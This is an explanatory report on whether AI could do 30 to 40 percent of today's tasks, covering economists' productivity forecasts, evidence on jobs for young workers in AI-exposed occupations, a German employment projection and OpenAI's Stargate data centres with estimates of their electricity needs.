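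AI has also come closer to doing whole tasks since June, and the best score on the freelance projects more than doubled between July and November. But on tasks where the newest models had to work out for themselves what mattered, they still fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. This is the kind of judgement Acemoglu had in mind. The evidence since June has weakened his claim that AGI is far off, at least for work on computers, but not his claim that the largest gains depend on something like AGI.

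He may be less certain than his estimate of 1 to 1.5 percent suggests. In July 2026 he signed an open letter with more than 200 others, including the economists Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), the letter urged governments to prepare for an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution". A 1.5 percent rise in GDP over a decade would be far smaller than that. Signing a call for research doesn't revise his forecast, but it suggests that he takes much larger effects seriously, perhaps over a longer period.

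### Forecasts that reach 30 percent

Two other groups have used nearly the same formula as Acemoglu with higher inputs, and both put the share of tasks at the bottom of Altman's range. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows their estimates alongside Acemoglu's and lets readers enter their own values.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel published their estimate in 2024, the same year as Acemoglu. Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues published theirs in September 2026 at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, and described three scenarios for 2030.

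| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek, modest | Korinek, substantial | Korinek, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of these where firms use it | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks affected | 4.6% | 30% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Productivity gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
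| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |

The third row is the product of the first two. (Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms. The table converts these to percentages, which is why multiplying down their columns doesn't give exactly their productivity gains.)

Aghion and Bunel's estimate of the productivity gain is about ten times Acemoglu's. Most of the difference comes from their share of tasks, which is six and a half times as large, and the rest comes mainly from the cost saving. The economists agree on how AI raises productivity but disagree about how much work it can do and how often using it will be profitable. Evidence from 2026 supports Aghion and Bunel on how much work AI can do. It doesn't yet show who is right about how often AI is profitable, because most firms still use it for few things.

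Under their forecast, the lower end of Altman's prediction would also be an ordinary result, with a productivity gain of less than 0.7 percentage points a year. But their 30 percent refers to tasks on which AI saves 40 percent of the labour, so AI would take over about 12 percent of all work, well below the 30 percent that a strict reading of Altman's words requires.

The extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to that reading. In it, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, or nearly a third of all the work in the economy, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). GDP is 32 percent larger than it would be without AI, and by 2030 it is growing by 15 percent a year. GDP rises much more than productivity, presumably because AI makes investment so profitable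 that the capital stock grows very fast.

In the substantial scenario, AI is used for 12 percent of tasks and GDP is 8.3 percent larger. In the modest one, the figures are 4 percent and 1.6 percent. The modest scenario's task share is almost the same as Acemoglu's forecast, but for 2030 instead of 2034.

Fortune notes that Anthropic doesn't say which scenario is most likely. The extreme one shows what the economy might look like if Altman were right by 2030, but it isn't a forecast that he will be. Anthropic sells AI, so projecting large benefits could help its business, though a scenario with nearly 12 percent unemployment does little to promote its products.

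Korinek and colleagues also surveyed American adults. Respondents' views varied widely, but the median answers were consistent with the substantial scenario. The typical respondent's expectations for 2030 so imply a task share of about 12 percent, which is well above Acemoglu's figure but well below Altman's.

### Forecasts of growth

Other economists and banks have forecast growth without estimating a share of tasks. In 2023 Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would raise global GDP by 7 percent and add 1.5 percentage points to annual US productivity growth over a decade. The McKinsey Global Institute expected AI and other automation together to add 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points to annual growth in advanced economies. Acemoglu wrote his paper partly to test such claims, and found them hard to reconcile with the evidence on individual tasks.

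In September 2026 Ben Moll and Alex Imas suggested a baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth a year, arguing that better technology takes a long and unpredictable time to raise GDP. They call themselves extremely bullish on AI, but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They were arguing against the much higher forecasts common at AI companies, such as Amodei's 10 to 15 percent a year.

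Their baseline is lower than Amodei's, but it is compatible with Altman's prediction. If the economy would have grown by 2 percent a year without AI, ten years at 4 to 5 percent would leave GDP 21 to 34 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. By Acemoglu's formula, AI would have to take over roughly 22 to 36 percent of all labour to produce that gain from existing tasks alone. New products and scientific advances would supply part of the gain, so the share could be lower. Someone can therefore reject double-digit growth and still expect AI to do a third of today's tasks, provided it takes a decade or more.

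### How good have AI forecasts been?

*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), by the AI writer Benjamin Todd, compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Most forecasters underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) made the largest errors. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly.

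Todd says, for example, that superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by his count they had reached $100 billion by July. He had himself predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, would be 32 percent at the end of the year, but it was 94 percent by September.

Company leaders made the most accurate predictions in his results, which is a reason to give Altman's guess more weight than an outsider might have given it in 2025. But the predictions he scored were largely about what AI could do and how much money its makers would earn. An AI company can double its revenue without its customers handing over many more tasks, and a model can go from 5 to 94 percent on a mathematics test without changing how an insurance office works. Within two years, Acemoglu's estimate of the share of work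 for which people use AI was too low by nearly half, but no one can yet show that his estimate for GDP was too low.

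## What would happen to jobs if AI did a third of today's tasks?

If AI did a third of today's tasks, the number of jobs could fall, hold steady or rise, depending mostly on how much more people bought as prices fell, where they spent the money they saved, and how quickly new kinds of work appeared. There is no direct evidence, because AI so far does only about 2 to 7 percent of American work. At that level, the United States has had no general loss of jobs, but employment has fallen among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI.

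Even a full list of the tasks AI takes over in each job would not be enough to predict employment. It would show how many people firms need to produce what they produce now, but firms usually sell more when their products get cheaper.

### When the price falls

Suppose 100 people prepare tax returns, and their wages are the only cost. AI takes over 35 percent of the labour in each return (the middle of Altman's range) and costs almost nothing. Preparing the same number of returns now takes 65 people. If competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving to customers, the price also falls by 35 percent, and some people who used to fill in their own forms will start paying for help.

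How many do so depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If e is 1, halving the price doubles sales. If e is 0.5, halving the price raises sales by only about 41 percent. In the example, sales grow by a factor of 0.65^(−e), and each return takes 0.65 times as much labour as before, so compared with its old level

employment = 0.65 × 0.65^(−e) = 0.65^(1 − e)

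| Elasticity (e) | Returns sold, if the price falls by 35% | Jobs, if the price falls by 35% | Jobs, if wages are only half the cost | Jobs, if the price stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +24% | −19% | −28% | −35% |
| 1 | +54% | no change | −21% | −35% |
| 1.5 | +91% | +24% | −13% | −35% |

In the last two columns, some of the assumptions no longer hold. If wages are half the cost of a return and the other costs don't change, the price falls by only 17.5 percent, and e would have to be above 2.2 for employment to rise. (Some of the other costs also pay for people's work, such as office cleaning, so extra sales would create a few jobs at suppliers too.) If a firm has no serious competitors and keeps the whole saving as profit, the price doesn't fall and 35 jobs are lost, whatever the elasticity. The price would also fall less if the AI were expensive.

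The formula also assumes that e stays the same however far the price falls. That is unlikely for tax returns, since hardly anyone needs two. When demand stops keeping up with productivity, employment can fall. Tawil (2026) points out in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that farm employment collapsed in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries because productivity rose so much faster than demand. Hand-weavers lost work and pay after the mechanised loom spread.

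The economist David Autor expects demand for healthcare, education and computer code to be almost limitless. Tawil doubts that this is true of law. An elasticity of 1 would mean that firms became twice as litigious if legal services cost half as much, and he doubts that the elasticity is that high. So far, radiology fits Autor's expectation. AI can outperform doctors at reading scans, yet radiologists are busier and better paid than ever, according to Brookings. Tawil also cites a study of Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018. These firms increased their employment by 23 percent because they used the machines to make new products. Some of that growth may have come at the expense of competitors, so it doesn't show that employment rose across their industries.

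New jobs elsewhere in the economy may replace those lost at the tax firms. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers spend 19 percent less on tax returns, even though they buy more of them. If they spend the difference on restaurant meals and home repairs, it pays for about as many jobs there as the tax firms lost, provided wages and other costs are similar. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers spend 24 percent more on tax returns, which leaves them less to spend at other businesses. So the elasticity for one product affects which industry people work in more than it affects how many people have work.

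Altman was talking about the whole economy, where AI would make many things cheaper at once. If AI did 35 percent of the labour in every product and wages stayed the same, people could afford 54 percent more of everything. Employment would not fall if they bought that much more, or if everyone worked shorter hours for the same weekly pay. It could fall if most of the gains went to AI companies and the firms using AI, and they spent the money on data centres and further automation. Tawil calls this one of the main disagreements between optimists and pessimists.

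### The rest of the job

If AI did 35 percent of the work, a dental practice with one receptionist could reduce its staffing to match only if she went part-time. An insurer with 300 claims handlers might manage with 195, but only if the remaining work divided neatly among them.

Automating some of a job's tasks often doesn't eliminate the job, because the tasks depend on one another. Tawil gives the example of a financial manager who builds financial models and makes investment decisions. AI could build the models, but the manager may need to work through one to understand its assumptions, or want an analyst who can explain the first draft and argue about the investment. Where tasks are this closely linked, a firm gains more by giving people other work than by cutting their jobs. Makers of AI sales software, for instance, promise to free sales staff from cold calls so they can spend more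 time on serious customers. Employers decide whether to use the freed time that way or cut staff.

Economists have begun to see both possibilities in their own profession. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers when it had about 35 staff, estimates that around ten people with AI could handle much of its analytical work. He considers meetings, testimony and persuasion less exposed. Casey Mulligan, a former economist at the council, said the AI tools he built in two federal offices helped increase demand for economists. Both accounts appear in EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), and each reflects only one person's experience or judgement. They are compatible if officials ask for more analysis when it takes fewer people to produce.

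People also prefer to have a person do some things that a machine could do. Tawil's examples include therapy, personal training, hospitality and crafts. If AI makes other things cheaper, people will have more to spend on such services. Because these services would still need about as many workers per customer, they could employ a larger share of the workforce. This would help a displaced bookkeeper only if she were able and willing to become, say, a good therapist or trainer.

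### How fast does new work appear?

Altman recalled to Burgard a statistic that about half the jobs in a society change over every 75 years, even without AI. The nearest research finding, which Tawil cites from work by Autor and colleagues, is that 60 percent of American jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. At a constant rate over those 78 years, new occupations would have made up half of all employment after about 59 years. Altman's figure was therefore roughly right, and if anything implied slightly too slow a rate of change.

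However, the research measures how much new work appeared. It doesn't show that old jobs disappeared at the same rate, which is what Altman's description of jobs changing over suggests. If a workforce grew to two and a half times its size and all the growth was in new occupations, 60 percent of its jobs would be new even if no old job had disappeared. A new job title can also be a narrower version of an old one.

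At the rate seen between 1940 and 2018, new occupations take about 37 years to make up 35 percent of employment. If AI took over 35 percent of today's work in ten years, and only new occupations could replace it, they would have to appear almost four times as fast. Existing occupations could also grow, so new ones might not have to replace all of the lost work. But Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that in past waves of technology, new occupations added most to employment when inventions helped workers rather than automating their tasks. An AI that does tasks from start to finish would be less favourable to this kind of job growth.

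Altman gave no date, and the effect on jobs depends heavily on how fast the change happens. If AI took over 35 percent of the work in ten years, firms would need about 4 percent less labour each year for the same output. Many could manage that by not replacing people who retire or leave. If it took three years, they would need 13 percent less each year, and far more of them would have to lay people off.

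### Three views of AI and jobs

Tawil sorts the best-known forecasts into three groups, which he calls the alarmed, the patient and the excited. The groups differ mainly on how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably and how many new jobs it will create.

| | Alarmed | Patient | Excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| People Tawil names | Dario Amodei, Anton Korinek, Sam Altman, Mustafa Suleyman | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, Daron Acemoglu | Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan, David Autor |
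| AI does many work tasks reliably | Within 5 to 10 years | After more than 10 years | Views differ |
| Job creation | Weak | Moderate | Strong |

People who are alarmed about jobs expect AI to be able to do the vast majority of tasks in most office professions within about a decade. They also expect employers to prefer AI and lay off many people, with too few new jobs to replace those lost. Amodei argues that earlier machines improved over decades, affected particular industries and left people an obvious role operating them. AI has improved within a few years and threatens junior staff in many fields at once, so people who lose one kind of office job may find that other kinds are disappearing too.

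Some people expect AI to change work over several decades. They think current models learn too differently from people to handle long, complex work, and make too many unpredictable mistakes. They also think the models will reach most firms slowly because firms have to reorganise around them. For comparison, factories took more than forty years to make full use of electricity. Acemoglu's forecast that AI will affect about 5 percent of tasks within ten years fits this view.

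Part of the patient case has weakened since Tawil wrote in April 2026. His main example of what AI couldn't do was the test on freelance projects, where the best model had completed 4.17 percent. By November the best score was 41.3 percent. The arguments about reliability and reorganisation don't depend on that test, and surveys still show that most firms use AI for little or nothing.

People excited about AI expect it to create more work than it removes. They think it will raise the value of the tasks it can't do, leave people with more money to spend and make new businesses possible. Andreessen and Tan, both venture capitalists, expect markets to produce this result on their own. Andreessen has written that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". That is hard to reconcile with what happened to hand-weavers, though it fits the history of total employment better. Autor thinks a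 good outcome is possible if society encourages uses of AI that help workers, but he describes his view as an argument about what could happen, not a forecast.

### Was Altman alarmed?

Tawil lists Altman among the alarmed, noting that Altman, Suleyman and Elon Musk have expressed sentiments similar to Amodei's. Tawil doesn't quote Altman or cite a particular statement. The Welt interview only partly supports describing Altman as alarmed.

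The match is closest on what AI will be able to do. Altman expected extraordinarily capable models by 2030, and doing 30 to 40 percent of all tasks is closer than it sounds to doing nearly everything in most office professions. Anthropic estimates that roughly 46 percent of American working hours are within reach of language models. If AI did 35 percent of all work, and hardly any of it was physical, it would be doing about three quarters of the work within reach of such models.

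Altman expected new jobs to replace the ones that disappeared, and he didn't predict mass layoffs. He didn't say whether there would be as many jobs as before or whether the same people would get them, but his position is still far from the alarmed view that there will be too few new jobs.

In the interview, Altman shared the alarmed group's view of the technology, but his view on jobs was closer to the excited group's. Tawil may have had other statements in mind, and he wrote a month before Altman spoke about entry-level jobs in May 2026.

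### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study first published in August 2025 and last updated a year later, provides the most detailed American evidence of an effect on jobs. It uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million workers in total. The main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The researchers divide occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, using the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*.

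Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent.

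Earlier versions of the study put the decline at 13 percent and then 16 percent, but those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at each firm. The simpler measure the researchers now prefer showed a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. The gap has therefore widened by four percentage points in eleven months, less than the headline figures suggest.

Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing more of them. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. The declines in employment are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks. Where they mostly use it to assist their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is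 good at what people learn from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and less good at what people learn from years of practice.

The study doesn't prove that AI caused the gap, and the researchers don't claim that it does. Rising interest rates or the growth of remote work could explain it instead, but accounting for either changes the results little, as does leaving out computer occupations or technology firms. Accounting for the share of people in each occupation who have degrees makes a large difference. It reduces the gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 18 to 9 percentage points, and in a second sample from 19 to 6. The 6-point gap is too small to distinguish from chance. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn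 at university, accounting for education also removes part of AI's real effect.

There is also some disagreement about when the decline in exposed occupations began. According to Brookings, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job advertisements in these occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT, and they consider higher interest rates a better explanation. In the Stanford data, the exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and then fell back, but by November 2022 they had only returned to their 2018 and 2019 position, and they kept falling for more than three years. The end of the boom alone wouldn't explain that later decline, which continued after interest rates had peaked.

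### Why Yale finds no effect

The Budget Lab at Yale has repeatedly found no sign that AI has changed overall employment. In its 2025 study, the share of people working in highly exposed jobs had stayed steady, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from those jobs, according to Brookings. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the early years of office computers and the internet, but the faster change began before ChatGPT was released. In an update on 14 October 2026, the lab again found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, EconoTimes reported.

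The small number of workers involved explains most of the conflict with the Stanford study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the Stanford sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups at the start. If employment among the young workers in those groups had grown by 10 percent instead of shrinking by 11, total employment in the sample would be at most 1.2 percent higher (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21). A shortfall that small, spread over many occupations, would barely change the national mix of jobs. The Yale researchers acknowledge this, and write that their method could miss a small fire on the stove but would detect a house burning down. The Stanford researchers agree that there has been no widespread displacement. In their sample, total employment grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent.

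The two teams also use different data. Yale's updates draw on the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, which represents the country well but includes few people of any one age in any one occupation. The Stanford team's ADP records are detailed enough to compare age groups within an occupation. However, the Stanford sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period. If young people are finding work at new, small companies, the main sample won't include them.

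The data sources disagree about the size of the problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey, for 2022 to 2024. Among young workers, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the survey, and the true gap in the survey could easily be zero. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where young workers in exposed occupations did worse than others in the ADP data and much better in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. The evidence for a large decline is therefore good in finance, technology and business services, but weak for young workers in general.

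*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, points in the same direction as the Stanford study. It finds that among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, initial employment has fallen by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them are going into lower-paying industries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found little change in base pay. Both can be true, since a graduate who can't get a job at a bank and works in a shop instead earns less even if pay at the bank stays the same.

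The evidence on pay is otherwise mixed. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) report a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in occupations where people use Claude heavily, and no effect on employment. They conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. But they find the largest effect among low-paid service workers and none among top earners, which is surprising because people use AI most in well-paid office work. Something other than AI may be affecting wages in those occupations. The Stanford researchers also found slower growth in base pay among exposed workers who stayed with the same firm, but the differences were small.

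Layoff counts are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. In the first nine months of 2025, employers announced 17,375 job cuts that they explicitly linked to AI, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). Such counts miss the people whom firms never hired. They can also include cuts that had little to do with AI because, as Brookings observes, a chief executive would rather credit AI than admit to hiring too many people after the pandemic.

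### A projection for Germany

Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB) has modelled how wide use of AI could affect jobs in Germany, where Altman gave his interview. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Zika, Hassemer and colleagues (2025) compare a future in which firms adopt AI widely with one in which present trends continue. In the model, AI creates or eliminates about 1.6 million jobs within 15 years. Total employment is nearly the same in both futures, which implies that roughly 800,000 jobs are lost and as many gained.

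In the first year, AI adds just over 50,000 jobs as firms build data centres and prepare their data. After five years there are almost 100,000 fewer jobs than there would have been without wide use of AI, and after ten years about 80,000 fewer. New kinds of business then make up the loss. IT and information services end up with about 110,000 more workers, while business services, which include call centres and secretarial work, have about 120,000 fewer. Highly qualified people fare worse than others, whereas earlier automation mainly affected people with fewer qualifications.

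The balance between job gains and losses is partly an assumption. Zika and colleagues write that past technologies rarely replaced all the work they could have and that employment often grew as other work appeared, and they chose their assumptions with this in mind. They have some evidence from Germany, where by 2022, 38 percent of employees were in occupations in which existing technology could do at least 70 percent of the tasks. Employment in those occupations had tended to grow more slowly than elsewhere, but it had not fallen, and in some of them it had grown strongly. A high share of automatable tasks therefore does not necessarily mean job losses, although most of this evidence comes from before ChatGPT.

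The German scenario also involves less automation than Altman described. In it, AI adds 0.8 percentage points a year to growth, which leaves the economy about 13 percent larger after 15 years. If the whole gain came from saving labour, AI would have to take over about 13 percent of all labour, by Acemoglu's formula. The share would be lower because part of the gain comes from using less material and starting new businesses. If AI did 30 to 40 percent of the work, it would replace at least twice as much labour, and more new work would have to appear to make up for the loss.

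Germany may have an easier time with this than most countries, because so many of its workers are about to retire. Even without wide use of AI, Zika and colleagues expect 4 million German jobs to disappear by 2040 and 3.1 million to appear, mainly because there will be fewer people to fill them. AI could then do work that employers can't find anyone to do. But the projection depends heavily on German firms inventing new products and services with AI. If they don't, or if foreign competitors do it better, the researchers expect the effect on employment to be clearly more negative throughout the 15 years.

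## Does the prediction depend on Stargate?

Altman's prediction depends on computing capacity, but not on Stargate in particular. He was talking about AI in general, and if OpenAI stopped building, people could still use Claude or Gemini for their tasks. OpenAI's competitors have large data centres too. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, two sites that don't belong to OpenAI had more computing power running in November 2026 than Stargate's flagship site in Abilene, Texas.

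### Where the link comes from

The link between Stargate and the task figure comes from Fortune. Its story of 26 September 2025 quoted Altman's sentence on tasks and, a few paragraphs later, discussed the energy and data centres that ChatGPT needs. It then quoted remarks Altman made at Abilene "this week", and Fortune kept the phrase "this week" when it republished the story in 2026. Altman said the Abilene site was a small fraction of what OpenAI was building, and that all of it still wouldn't meet the demand for ChatGPT.

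The Abilene event was on 23 September, two days before the Welt interview. Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) called it a media spectacle to counter critics. Altman's remark there was about ChatGPT, which people use for recipes and homework as well as for work, so it is little help in estimating how much data center capacity AI would need to do the economy's tasks.

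In the Welt interview, Altman discussed infrastructure only after giving the task figure, in answer to other questions. He said he and the German chancellor had talked about building it in Germany. Burgard objected that electricity there costs about three times as much as in the United States. Altman agreed that energy costs were a challenge, and said that running the servers in another country would be "a very valid choice". Near the end, Burgard referred to Stargate, though not by name, as the big initiative Altman had announced at the White House just after Donald Trump's inauguration. Altman praised Trump for making it easier to build infrastructure in the United States. He didn't mention the share of tasks again.

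### What Stargate is

OpenAI and SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, announced Stargate on 21 January 2025 as a new company that would build AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. According to SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), Stargate planned to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. Its first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment firm MGX. It aimed to secure 10 gigawatts of capacity by 2029. One gigawatt can power roughly 750,000 American homes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*.

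In the week of the Welt interview, OpenAI (2025) added five sites, which brought its plans to nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had passed 10 gigawatts. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) explains that this figure refers to signed contracts, and most of the capacity didn't exist yet. Bloomberg adds that "Stargate" has become a catchall brand for OpenAI's data-centre plans.

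Those plans have kept growing. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) describes a 3.2-gigawatt site in Georgia. In August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus, as large as the whole original target, from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026).

Much less is running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) surveyed the seven US sites in April, when only Abilene was operating. The table adds any later updates.

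| Site | Planned power (gigawatts) | Expected completion | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | 2026 | Running (November 2026) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | End of 2028 | Under construction (November 2026) |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | End of 2028 | Under construction (September 2026) |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | End of 2028 | No computing power online (July 2026) |
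| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | End of 2028 | Foundation work (April 2026) |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | End of 2028 | Foundation work (April 2026) |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Unknown | Some land cleared (April 2026) |

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the flagship site's computing equipment can draw 824 megawatts, about as much as the city of San Diego uses on average. Cooling and other needs account for the rest of the site's 1.2 gigawatts. The site cost about $31 billion and has the computing power of roughly a million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Oracle confirmed in September that six of the eight buildings were ready, and Epoch AI infers from the pace of construction that the last two were ready by November.

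Some of the other sites look late. In September 2025, OpenAI expected Lordstown to be operating in 2026, and thought that Lordstown and Milam County together could reach 1.5 gigawatts within eighteen months, or by March 2027.

### From tasks to electricity

When a model does a task, it produces output, such as text, code or instructions to other software. Chips perform calculations for every piece of that output, and they need electricity to run and to stay cool. The electricity that AI needs for work is therefore

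P = H × S × m × e

H is the hours of work in the economy, S is the share of tasks that AI does, m is the computing needed to do what a person does in an hour, and e is the electricity used per unit of computing.

There are reasonable figures for e. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* says that more than 5 gigawatts would run over 2 million chips, which works out to about 2.5 kilowatts per chip. Newer chips do more with the same power. According to Epoch AI's April figures, Abilene needs about 1.2 kilowatts for the computing power of one H100, while most of the later sites should need about 0.5 kilowatts. So e may fall by around 60 percent.

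To calculate m, the missing quantity, we would need to know how much output a typical work task takes, how long agents run and how often they have to start again. No good average for any of these seems to be public. We also don't know how OpenAI divides its chips between training new models, private users and business customers.

The formula can still show how much depends on m. The table compares the electricity AI would need to do 30 percent of American work with what it uses for work today. The figures are based on an assumed 60 percent fall in e, with 2.1 and 7 percent as the low and high estimates of AI's present share of the work.

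| Computing per hour of human work | If AI does 2.1% now | If AI does 7% now |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of today's | 0.6 times as much | 0.2 times as much |
| Same as today | 5.7 times | 1.7 times |
| Ten times today's | 57 times | 17 times |

In the top row, AI could do 30 percent of the tasks in the economy with less electricity than it uses for work now, but in the bottom row, reaching that share would require an enormous amount of construction.

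Epoch AI estimates that the seven planned sites would together provide as much computing power as about 20 million H100s. Running around the clock, that many chips would provide 3.4 billion hours of H100 time a week. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, and if they average 35 hours a week, 30 percent of their work is about 1.7 billion hours. The sites would therefore provide about two hours of H100 time for each hour of human work AI did, or an hour and a half if AI did 40 percent. At 30 percent, the Abilene site alone could provide about six minutes for each hour of work.

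A model can draft a letter in seconds, but two hours may not be enough for an agent that works on a project all day, tries several approaches and has another model check the results. Less than two hours would really be available, because training and private use need the same chips and most people want their work done during office hours. If Altman meant the world economy, seven sites in the United States would be far too few.

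### Cheaper tasks and longer runs

Models keep getting more efficient, which lowers m for any given task. But people are also giving AI longer tasks. The agents in the test on freelance projects could work on each one for up to a day. That limit doesn't show how long a typical project took, but it is far longer than an AI needs to answer a question in a chat. Altman's prediction, read strictly, requires people to delegate whole tasks, which needs the most computing. Efficiency gains could still outweigh the growth in computing from longer tasks, but there isn't enough public data to tell.

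Altman expects total demand for computing to grow even if models need less of it. Three weeks after the Welt interview, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether superintelligence might turn out not to need much computing, which would make investing in computing a bet against progress. Altman was sure that very smart models could run on much less, but he replied that people always want more energy when it gets cheaper, and that he would bet the same is true of computing. He was more worried that the industry might be "chasing a dead-end paradigm", and would have to replace its equipment if a different kind of computer took over.

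His answer is a good argument for building data centres, but it has little to do with his prediction. New uses of AI need chips but don't count towards his figure, so OpenAI could use every data centre it builds at full capacity while AI did far less than 30 percent of existing tasks.

So far, the work AI does hasn't grown as fast as computing capacity. Computing power at Abilene quadrupled from September 2025 to May 2026, by Epoch AI's estimates. The share of working time that AI saved Americans rose only from 1.7 to 2.2 percent between surveys in August 2025 and May 2026. This is weak evidence, since Abilene is one of many sites and OpenAI uses part of it for training. But it fits survey results showing that the average user saves little time and most firms use AI for few things. More chips wouldn't directly change either, although they can lead to better models that people trust with more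 work.

### The models OpenAI held back

Capacity can also limit which models people get to use. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI had built models more advanced than GPT-5 but, according to Altman, couldn't release them because it lacked the infrastructure. Nobody outside the company could check this. A model can cost more to run than customers will pay, and a company could describe that as a lack of capacity.

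Abilene had one building fully running at about the time of the interview, and it now has eight. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there and, in April 2026, described it as its smartest model yet. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Whatever OpenAI was holding back in 2025, its customers now have much better models than GPT-5.

By November 2026, Altman was warning suppliers against expecting too much from OpenAI. Duprey (2026), in *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*, reports him saying that many chipmakers assume OpenAI and Anthropic will buy most of what they make, while OpenAI has only "some limited amount of demand and data centers". He still expected demand for computing to grow in the long run. Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, said that demand was still higher than supply. OpenAI was also still adding capacity. On the day of Altman's warning, Dina (2026),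 in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reported a six-year agreement for another 457 megawatts.

### What could stop the building

Cowen asked Altman what he would want more of to get more computing. Altman answered "electrons" and named natural gas as the most likely short-term source. OpenAI's partners have turned to gas. Thomas (2026), in *Texas Clears the Way*, reports that the Shackelford County site received a permit for 620 gas engines in November 2026. An earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs. Texas had just resumed approving such plants after a two-month pause, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on halting all data-centre permits until new rules were in place.

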